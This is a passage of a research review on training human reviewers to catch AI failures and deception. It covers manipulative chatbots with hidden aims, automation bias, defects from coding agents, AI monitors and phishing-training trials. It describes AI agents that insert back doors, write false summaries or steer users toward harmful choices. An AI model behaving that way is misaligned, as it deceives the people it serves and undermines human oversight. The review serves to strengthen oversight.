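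The charity request is a kind of clean item, because someone with good judgment could reasonably agree to it. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including this one, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the game built a general resistance to honest and manipulative requests alike. There were some hints of better judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, players offered the charity more than the video group did ($72 against $63 on average) and the manipulative chatbot less ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and participants knew they wouldn't lose real money.

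A workshop for French schoolchildren had a similarly mixed result. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 116 students aged about 13 to 15 science problems to solve with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these left out information the chatbot needed.

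Students who had attended the workshop rejected 48.5% of the poor questions, compared with 33.3% for the other students. They also rejected more of the good questions, 25.6% against 20.8%, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Their d′, which measures how well they told poor questions from good ones, was 0.53 against 0.28, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The workshop made students less willing to accept poor questions, but the study couldn't establish that it made them better at telling the two kinds apart.

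The workshop did seem to help students respond to their doubts. After accepting a poor question, those who had attended asked the chatbot a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who hadn't. Attendees also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. They could replace a good question without losing marks, whereas other students who replaced one tended to give a worse final answer.

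False alarms do less harm when reviewers know how to check their doubts. An engineer who doubts a sound code change and runs a quick test loses a few minutes, whereas rejecting the change outright may mean someone has to write it again. A course that teaches these checks could reduce the harm from suspicion even if it didn't reduce the number of false alarms.

The poor questions were merely incomplete, so the students weren't dealing with deception. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the school timetable, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test.

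### Warnings during a conversation

A company could help people while they talk to an AI system instead of training them beforehand. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice without telling them that it had a harmful hidden aim. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might get a chatbot that tried to steer them towards risky investments. For about half the participants, the chat window labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the chatbot was trying to achieve.

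People who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw the warnings. The warned group also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results can't show whether the warnings improved people's judgment or only made them distrustful. The experiment also didn't test whether people could recognise manipulation once the warnings were gone, a skill a training course would need to teach.

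The warnings were unusually accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan. Before writing each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic it would use, if any, and the chat window displayed this. Companies can't rely on a deceptive agent to disclose its tactics. Smith and colleagues had an AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two researchers who had read the same 100 replies.

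The two researchers agreed only moderately, so replies like these would be harder to label for a test than a false statement about a code change. Designers could avoid some disputes over labels by using a chatbot that records its tactics, as this one did.

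## Does practice with AI failures reduce over-reliance on AI?

In small laboratory experiments, people who had seen an automated system fail checked it more carefully afterwards and missed fewer of its later mistakes. The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of failure they had seen. These experiments used a simulated spacecraft with a simple diagnostic program, not a modern AI system. Studies from 2026 found that people also rely too much on coding agents and chatbots, but none of these studies tested a training course.

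### Trusting silence and trusting advice

Suppose the company with the newsletter program adds an AI monitor that flags suspicious code changes and explains what is wrong with them. Reviewers could rely on it too much in two ways. If the monitor doesn't flag the change that emails customers who have opted out, a reviewer may approve the change without looking for problems. Psychologists call this an omission error, which means failing to act because the system gave no warning. The monitor could also flag the change but give the wrong reason, such as a slow database request. A reviewer who gets the request sped up and then approves the change makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice.

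Both errors can result from complacency, which means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. In automation bias, a person relies on the system's advice, or the lack of it, instead of doing their own checks. Researchers don't always distinguish the two terms in the same way. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, while other researchers count both kinds of error as automation bias.

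### Experiencing failures in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures reduces over-reliance more than a warning does. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's air supply. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended what to do. The students could check the aid against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading appeared only after a mouse click, and only for ten seconds, so the researchers could tell exactly what each student had checked. The students also had to divide their attention between this work and two small side tasks.

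Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 students and excluded one for not following the instructions. All of them learned to find faults without the aid, and the researchers warned them that it could fail. For half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they knew about the misses. The others trained with an aid that caught all ten.

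The 100-minute test followed immediately. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| | Experienced missed faults in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
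| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The large difference at the first missed fault is based on very few people. The percentages correspond to eight out of ten in the warned group and two out of eleven in the other. By the second missed fault the difference had almost disappeared, apparently because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first one. The main benefit of the training was that people made their first mistake during practice instead of during the test.

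That benefit could be larger for code reviewers. A fault in the spacecraft soon pushed the readings outside their normal range, whereas a back door in a program can go unnoticed for months. A reviewer who approves code with a back door may never find out, and so may not learn from the mistake.

Experience of missed faults did not reduce the other kind of error, accepting a wrong diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students made this error, with almost equal shares in the two groups. The comparison is weakened because the aid had already missed two faults in the test by then, so the warned group had experienced missed faults too. But the groups had also checked the diagnoses equally thoroughly during the first nine faults, when only one group had seen the aid fail.

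In a companion experiment, also with 24 people, the aid instead gave some trainees wrong diagnoses. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning. They didn't look at the readings any more often when there was no alarm, but this result came from an exploratory analysis.

A later experiment with 45 people used a similar simulation and tested them a week after training. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did.

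People therefore seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues point out that this is partly good. If an aid's alarms are unreliable but its diagnoses have always been right, it makes sense to doubt only the alarms. Such narrow distrust becomes a problem when the training includes one kind of failure and the work includes several.

An exercise for the newsletter company's reviewers should therefore include failures in everything they rely on. In one item the monitor could miss a flaw, and in another it could flag a flaw but explain it wrongly. In a third the agent's summary could be false, and in a fourth the tests could pass because none of them covers the broken requirement. Reviewers who practise only on flaws the monitor missed may become good at searching unflagged changes but still believe every explanation the monitor gives.

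### Can training prevent automation bias?

An influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It found the bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. The conclusion is surprising at first sight because Manzey also worked on the spacecraft experiments.

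The experiments support the claim if "prevented" means eliminated, because two students still overlooked the first missed fault after training on missed faults. The experiments also suggest that warnings don't work well, since most of the warned students overlooked that fault. But every student received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether a warning is better than no warning.

The conclusion is too strong if it means that training makes no useful difference. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also published in 2010) provides the best evidence against that reading, from a larger experiment on the same simulation. The researchers warned 88 engineering students that the aid was good but not perfect. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

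The aid's final wrong diagnosis was accepted by nine of the 44 students who hadn't seen it fail before (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen one early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the rest. The students who had seen the failure regained their stated trust in the aid over the session, but their checking stayed almost complete.

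This experiment tested a failure during work, which is closer to a live check than to a training course. The failure was the same kind as the one in the final test, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson would have carried over to missed alarms. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so nobody knows whether the students would have been as careful a month later.

More checking doesn't prevent every error either. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the readings that contradicted it. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". An exercise for code reviewers could guard against it by asking them to write down what each test showed before giving a verdict.

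### Overseeing a coding agent

The study closest to the work of code reviewers found the same weaknesses, although it wasn't designed to test training. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed in two others, and had a blatant defect that made the checks fail in the remaining two. The researchers told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

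One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, although they did some checking beyond the automatic checks in 65 cases. The main way to find a defect was to run a test whose result could expose it, and they did this in only 35 cases. In five of those 35, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant, much like the students who misremembered the nitrogen flow.

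In 79% of cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they need more training.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share fixed. Using agents every day evidently isn't the same as practising on their failures, perhaps because users seldom find out what they have missed.

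After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before but more often recognised what the results meant. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly.

This looks like learning from failure, but people may have just got used to the tasks. The study can't rule that out because everyone saw their results, so there was no control group. The comparison also covers only defects, so it doesn't show whether people became more likely to change code that was already correct. After people saw their results, their average confidence rating on the silent defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

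A visible failure seemed to have a much shorter effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

If the effect does fade that fast, it is unclear why the spacecraft students were still checking carefully 20 correct diagnoses after a failure. Possibly it was because they had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis that looked like any other. The programmers had seen the automatic checks catch a defect, which could just as easily have taught them to rely on the checks. This would be a reason for exercises to use failures that reviewers have to discover, or at least learn about only after giving a verdict.

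### Assistants that are always wrong

Four experiments on chatbots suggest that people need feedback to learn that an AI assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer.

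People were told the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth question was one that people were unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and used a fifth question that they had answered correctly and felt very sure of, so the chatbot had to persuade them to give up a correct answer. The table shows how many people adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

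| The chatbot's first four answers | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, with feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people relied much less on the chatbot that was always wrong. The conversations lasted only a minute or two on average and nobody tested people again later, so this wasn't a test of a training course. But it is the only one of the 2026 studies that randomly assigned people to experience an AI's failures with or without being told about them, and it suggests that people learn very little from those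 failures unless they are told about them.

But feedback confirming that an AI has been right can evidently make its next falsehood more convincing. After the chatbot had been right four times, 67% of people who had received feedback let it persuade them to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. This matters for AI agents, which may do honest work hundreds of times before they mislead anyone. A training session made up mostly of clean items, with the right verdict shown after each one, could build the same trust. Designers could put some of the planted items after a long run of clean ones, so that reviewers also practise doubting an agent with a good record.

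People learned how far to trust the chatbot but showed little sign of getting better at judging its answers. In the first experiment, the chatbot's answer to the fifth question was right about half the time. People adopted 76% of its right answers and 82% of its wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The distrust that is sensible toward a chatbot that is always wrong would lead a reviewer to reject a lot of good work from an agent that is usually right.

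They also couldn't tell error from deception. People who had talked to the chatbot that was always wrong rated the chance that it was making mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. Reviewers who have to decide whether to report suspected sabotage would need to distinguish the two better, and telling them only that an answer was wrong probably won't help.

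The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer model, with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Across all the conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is no clear difference. A good record may therefore increase trust in an AI system more than it would increase trust in a colleague.

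### Research that only confirms the answer

Giving people more time to check an AI's answer doesn't necessarily help, because they may look mainly for signs that it is right. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied it in 106 freelancers who judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that most but not all of the answers were right (75% were).

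After reading each answer, the freelancers researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. On average, they ended up more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One possible reason, based on their own explanations, is that several took finding no contradiction as evidence for the answer. They knew little about the subject and might not have recognised a contradiction.

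Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They did no better than the others, getting 73% of their final verdicts right compared with 74%. An AI system that can't identify its own error is badly placed to direct a reviewer to it. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

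This experiment tested guidance rather than training, but it shows a habit that training would have to change. Reviewers need to decide what they would expect to find if the output were wrong, then look for it. In the newsletter change, a reviewer would find the flaw by searching for the line that excludes customers who have opted out, but not by checking that the rest of the code looks normal.

The results also show that an overall score can be misleading. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have been right on 75% of the questions, slightly more often than the people who spent 20 minutes researching each one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar partly explains an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to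 the rest. This works well when the model is usually right, but the model's mistakes on hard questions go undetected.

Reviewers can over-rely on AI even when they see only the cases in which it has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions that the researchers passed to people because the AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them, yet people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show the same pattern. A company could similarly ask reviewers to list what a change should do before they read the agent's summary, although this would alter the job as much as it would train the reviewers.

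### Relying too little

Training against over-reliance could also make people ignore good advice, which they already do in some settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer by taking good advice, but abandoned a right answer for bad advice only 1.7% of the time. Teams that were good at answering questions weren't necessarily good at using AI, and one strong team used the AI's advice too little.

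For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues for measuring false alarms alongside hits. The spacecraft experiments mostly measured whether people caught the aid's mistakes. Extra checking also took little effort in those experiments, since each check took one click, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant increase in the time students spent on each diagnosis. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. A company that trains its reviewers on AI failures should therefore record both their false alarms and the extra time they spend on sound changes.

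## Does simulated-attack training change behaviour at work?

In the largest controlled trials, training employees with fake phishing emails made little difference to how often they clicked. In one trial with nearly 20,000 people, the failure rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower in trained groups than in an untrained group. In another with over 14,000, trained employees did worse. Some studies report much larger gains, but most of them had no untrained group for comparison.

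A phishing email poses as a message from a trusted sender to get the reader to click a harmful link or reveal a password. Many employers regularly send their staff simulated phishing emails, and people who click land on a page explaining their mistake. Software records every click, so researchers can follow thousands of people through months of ordinary work. These exercises therefore provide the largest body of field evidence on training people with fake attacks.

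Reading email differs from reviewing in ways that affect the results. An employee opens an email to get on with other work and may never wonder whether it is genuine, whereas a reviewer's job is to check every item. The reviewer also has to give a verdict, while an employee who doesn't click may have spotted the fake, ignored it or never opened it. The usual exercise also includes no genuine emails as test items, so it can't distinguish employees who are good at recognising fakes from those who are suspicious of everything.

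### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed phishing exercises at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. In each of eight months between January and October 2023, the organisation sent 19,789 employees one fake email, drawn from a set of ten. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

The organisation had randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a fixed page of tips or an interactive lesson with questions, with advice that was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

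The table shows the failure rates for seven of the ten emails. The last column averages the four trained groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Untrained group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
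| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. Overall failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook email to 30.8% for the one about vacations. No kind of training did best on every email.

The 1.7-point figure may understate the training's effect on people who saw it, because employees saw a lesson only if they clicked. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, so about nine in ten people in the "trained" groups had seen no lesson when the second email arrived. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. An employer deciding whether to buy such a programme should still use the 1.7-point figure, because it includes everyone the programme fails to reach.

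All employees also had to take a general security course every year, so there was no group without it for comparison. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and how often they failed.

### Most people closed the lesson

Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the kind of training, between 37% and 51% had no recorded time on the page, although software that blocks scripts could account for some of these. Employees completed 24% of sessions. They were about as likely to complete a repeat session as their first, so boredom with repeated lessons probably wasn't the main reason so few were finished.

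Among employees assigned interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of failing a later email than those who hadn't. This would reduce a 12% chance of failing to about 10%.

The interactive lesson may not have caused the benefit, since people who choose to finish a security lesson may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues point out that if this were the whole explanation, employees who finished the fixed page of tips should have shown the same benefit, but they did not. However, finishing an interactive lesson took more effort, because employees had to answer every question rather than just click a button at the end, so those who finished it could have been a more careful group.

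### When trained employees did worse

In an earlier trial, employees who received training were more likely to fall for later fake emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent 14,733 employees of a large company eight fake emails over 15 months. When employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password, only half of them saw a training page.

The half with training clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), compared with 3,087 times (about 5.2%) for the half without. The trained half also took more dangerous actions, 2,730 compared with 2,155.

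The page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. This evidence is weak because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited gave complete answers. Reading the page was also voluntary, so the result doesn't show that compulsory training would do harm.

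Warnings above the emails worked much better than training. The third of employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw short warnings and 1,289 for those who saw detailed ones. But the company added warnings only to the fake emails, so employees could have learned that a warning meant an exercise. In ordinary use, warnings would also appear on harmless emails, and people might start to ignore them.

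The company also had a button for reporting suspicious emails, which provided rare data on false alarms. Of 7,191 reports about emails from outside the exercise, 3,531 were about harmless messages and 2,371 were about spam or unwanted newsletters. Fewer than one in five were about anything more serious. The comparison of trained and untrained employees covers only clicks and dangerous actions, so it can't show whether training made people report more harmless emails.

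### Reminders or lessons?

A later trial suggests that people benefit more from a reminder than from the lesson. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some people who entered their login details immediately saw a training page. Others saw no lesson but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would lead to compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed.

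The table covers employees who fell for at least one of the emails.

| Response to a failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |

Both responses reduced repeated failures, with no significant difference between them. The warning email didn't teach people how to spot a fake, so Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from reminding people of the risk of attack. However, the email also brought in the manager and threatened extra work, and the trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of this pressure.

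The counts behind the last column are also small. One of 151 trained people fell for all three emails, compared with two of 136 who received the warning and ten of 127 in the control group. A reminder might also wear off after six weeks. That could explain why the 15-month trial found no benefit from training, but not why it found harm.

Employees in the warning groups who failed twice had to complete the training, and their managers checked that they did. Neither this requirement nor the offer of a box of chocolates for reporting a fake brought a significant improvement. In interviews, even the people who had failed most often said they learned nothing new or useful from the lesson. They seemed to have failed through inattention rather than lack of knowledge.

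### Why a falling click rate proves nothing

In the untrained group at UC San Diego Health, 31.0% failed on the vacation email and 1.6% failed on the Outlook email. If the organisation had trained everyone, sent the vacation email in spring and sent the Outlook email in autumn, the failure rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2%. The training would have looked highly effective, but the fall would have come entirely from sending an easier email.

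This is a problem for the most encouraging recent study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated attack had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The monthly failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, which the researchers attribute to the training.

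The study had no untrained group, and failure rates for its 31 emails ranged from 0% to 36%. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. New employees, who made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods, accounted for about a quarter of failures, so the rate also depended on how many people had just joined. The paper compares its result with an industry average of 4.1%, but that figure comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, and covers organisations that also train their staff.

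Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email didn't fall for another. Training may not be the reason, because in the Swiss trial more than two-thirds of the untrained people who fell for an email didn't fall for another either. The untrained people had fewer chances to fail again, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that many people will stop failing without any lesson.

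Earlier studies that found gains had similar weaknesses. Ho and colleagues describe three of them. Two tracked falling failure rates but had no untrained group for comparison, and the third, with 19,000 employees, used a statistical model instead of a randomised comparison. A randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues in 2014 found no significant effect.

A missing control group can also make training look useless. In a study by Gordon and colleagues, employees who had failed at least five tests had to take an intensive course, and afterwards they still failed more often than their colleagues. But they had been more likely to fail from the start. A fair test would have compared them with equally susceptible employees who didn't take the course.

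More recent results depend partly on how researchers measure success. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports that training was ineffective in an experiment with 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm. Yet *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), a poster by the same researchers, reports that interactive training raised the reporting of suspicious emails by 37% compared with a control group. Training could increase reporting without reducing clicks on phishing links.

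Both works graded their emails with the Phish Scale, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology created in 2019. *How to Scale a Phish* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains that the scale rates how hard a phishing email is to detect, based on its visible clues and how well its story fits the recipient's work. An employer could use the scale to choose emails of similar difficulty, but still couldn't rule out the effects of holidays or new staff.

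### What can old records show?

Most employers have years of records showing who clicked on fake phishing emails, but no untrained group for comparison. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the effect of training from such records, covering 19,341 employees of a large university and 17 fake emails. People who had clicked on one fake clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Either the experience made them more likely to click, or they were already more prone to it.

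The researchers made two corrections. The first deals with each person's changing history, such as how often they have already clicked or reported an email. It gives each record a weight, built up by multiplying this ratio over all the emails so far:

P(the person's action, given their job and the email) ÷ P(the person's action, given their job, the email and their history)

The first correction gives less weight to a click from someone who has clicked many times, because that click is expected, and more weight to a click from someone with a clean record. After this weighting, the recorded history should no longer predict who clicks. The second correction accounts for lasting differences between people, using clues such as whether they clicked on their first simulated attack.

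| Correction | Estimated increase in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| Changing history only | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Hydari and colleagues conclude that the true effect probably lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points, and that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. The second conclusion follows from the lower figure, which is just over a tenth of the uncorrected estimate, but not from the upper figure, which is about six-tenths of it.

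Even if the range is right, it doesn't prove that the lesson did harm. Everyone who clicked was sent to the training page, so there are no untrained clickers to compare them with. Clicking without any bad consequence may have made people careless, and the lesson may have partly corrected this. To find out, the university would have needed to withhold the page from a random selection of clickers.

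An earlier click made people more likely to click again, by about 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to curiosity, and by 11 points when it used exactly the same ones. By contrast, the students who ran a simulated spacecraft became more watchful for the kind of failure they had experienced. This may be because an experimenter made sure they understood what they had missed, whereas email users could close the page at once.

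### What AI-written emails change

AI systems can tailor a fake email to each employee at little cost, which helps both attackers and trainers. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university in which AI-written emails posing as internal messages worked as well as ones written by communications professionals.

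Personal details seem to make the emails more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write fake emails for 180 US workers, using increasing amounts of information about their jobs. When the model knew only the person's workplace, participants said they would open the link in 32% of cases. When it also knew their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project, this rose to 43%. Among those who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%.

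Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because they didn't write lesson plans. A course that teaches people to look for clumsy writing therefore won't teach them the more useful check, which is whether the request makes sense for their job.

These participants knew that every email was fake and only said what they would do, so the percentages don't predict real clicks. The test also included no genuine emails, so it couldn't show whether people could tell the difference. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) was better suited to measuring this because each person rated three phishing emails and two harmless ones. For ethical reasons, it didn't send AI-written attacks to the people they targeted. An employer that used real coworkers' names in its exercises would face similar concerns.

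There is little evidence yet that AI can improve the training itself. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 students after half an hour of learning. Those with an AI coach averaged 93% on a phishing quiz, against 85% for those who took a commercial course and 82% for those with no training. The quiz tested their knowledge but didn't measure how they would handle phishing emails in a busy inbox.

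AI-written exercises also make click rates harder to compare over time. If an employer replaces stock emails with tailored ones halfway through the year, the click rate may rise even if the training is working.

### Which lessons apply to code reviewers?

The small gains from phishing training are a poor guide to how much training would help code reviewers. Most employees spent seconds on a lesson they hadn't asked for, and their main difficulty may have been remembering to be suspicious. Reviewers already know that checking is their job, and a company can give them an hour of paid time to practise. They may still be inattentive when they have too many changes to review.

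Reviewers should also get feedback whether they catch or miss a planted flaw. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then fell for the eighth, so people who pass one test may still have something to learn. A reviewer who rejects a flawed change for the wrong reason needs an explanation of the flaw as much as one who approves it.

Tests of reviewer training also need an untrained comparison group. The newsletter company could randomly choose half its reviewers to take a course in March and the rest to take it in June. In May, all of them would review the same set of changes, some with planted flaws and some clean, with the same tools and time limits. Suppose both halves had caught 50% of the flaws in an earlier exercise. If the trained half now caught 70% and the waiting half 62%, the course would have added about 8 points, not the full 20 that the trained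 half gained. The company should compare false alarms in the same way.

The company could also send the waiting half a short reminder before the May exercise that summaries are sometimes false. If they then did as well as the trained half, the reminder would be the cheaper choice. The company should count everyone assigned to the course, including those who didn't finish, or it would again be comparing conscientious people with everyone else.

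## How many planted items does it take to judge one reviewer?

Judging by airport baggage screening, it takes about 100 to 200 planted items per reviewer to sort reviewers into rough groups, and often several hundred if the score has serious consequences for them. The newsletter company would need far fewer items per person to compare the half of its reviewers it has trained with the half still waiting for training, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across a group but not for one reviewer who takes one short test.

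### Luck on a 20-item test

Suppose a test contains 20 planted flaws and the pass mark is 16. Let p be a reviewer's true hit rate, meaning the share they would catch over a very long series of similar items. The chance of catching exactly k flaws out of n is

P(k) = n! ÷ [k! (n − k)!] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part with factorials counts the different sets of k flaws that the reviewer could catch, and the rest gives the chance of each set. For a reviewer who truly catches 70% of flaws, the chance of catching exactly 16 is 4,845 × 0.7¹⁶ × 0.3⁴, or 13.0%. The chances of catching 17, 18, 19 and 20 are 7.2%, 2.8%, 0.7% and 0.1%. These five chances add up to a 24% chance of passing. The same sum for a reviewer who truly catches 80% is 63%, so this reviewer fails 37% of the time.

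| True hit rate | Chance of catching at least 16 of 20 | Chance of catching at least 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

The 70% reviewer is much less likely to pass the longer test, but the 80% reviewer still fails it 44% of the time. Someone whose true hit rate equals the pass mark will pass and fail about equally often, however long the test is.

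Retakes increase the chance of passing by luck. If the 70% reviewer can take the 20-item test three times, with new items each time, they have a 56% chance of passing at least once.

The calculation assumes that catching one flaw is independent of catching any other. If eight of the 20 flaws are disabled tests, a reviewer who never looks for disabled tests will miss all eight. The result then depends heavily on that one habit, and is only as precise as a result based on fewer, unrelated flaws.

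Research on spotting AI-made images often uses tests this short. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people classify 20 images per session, and their average accuracy was 54%. Even if they had all been equally skilled, about one session in nine would have ended with a score of 70% or more by luck. Geissler and colleagues showed each person ten fakes and five real images, so each real image mistaken for a fake raised that person's false-alarm rate by 20 points. Such tests can work well for comparing large groups, which is how Geissler's team used theirs.

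Measuring sensitivity (d′) takes clean items as well, and chance affects both halves of the calculation. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and φ the height of the normal curve at a given point, the variance of d′ is approximately

H(1 − H) ÷ [planted items × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [clean items × φ(z(F))²]

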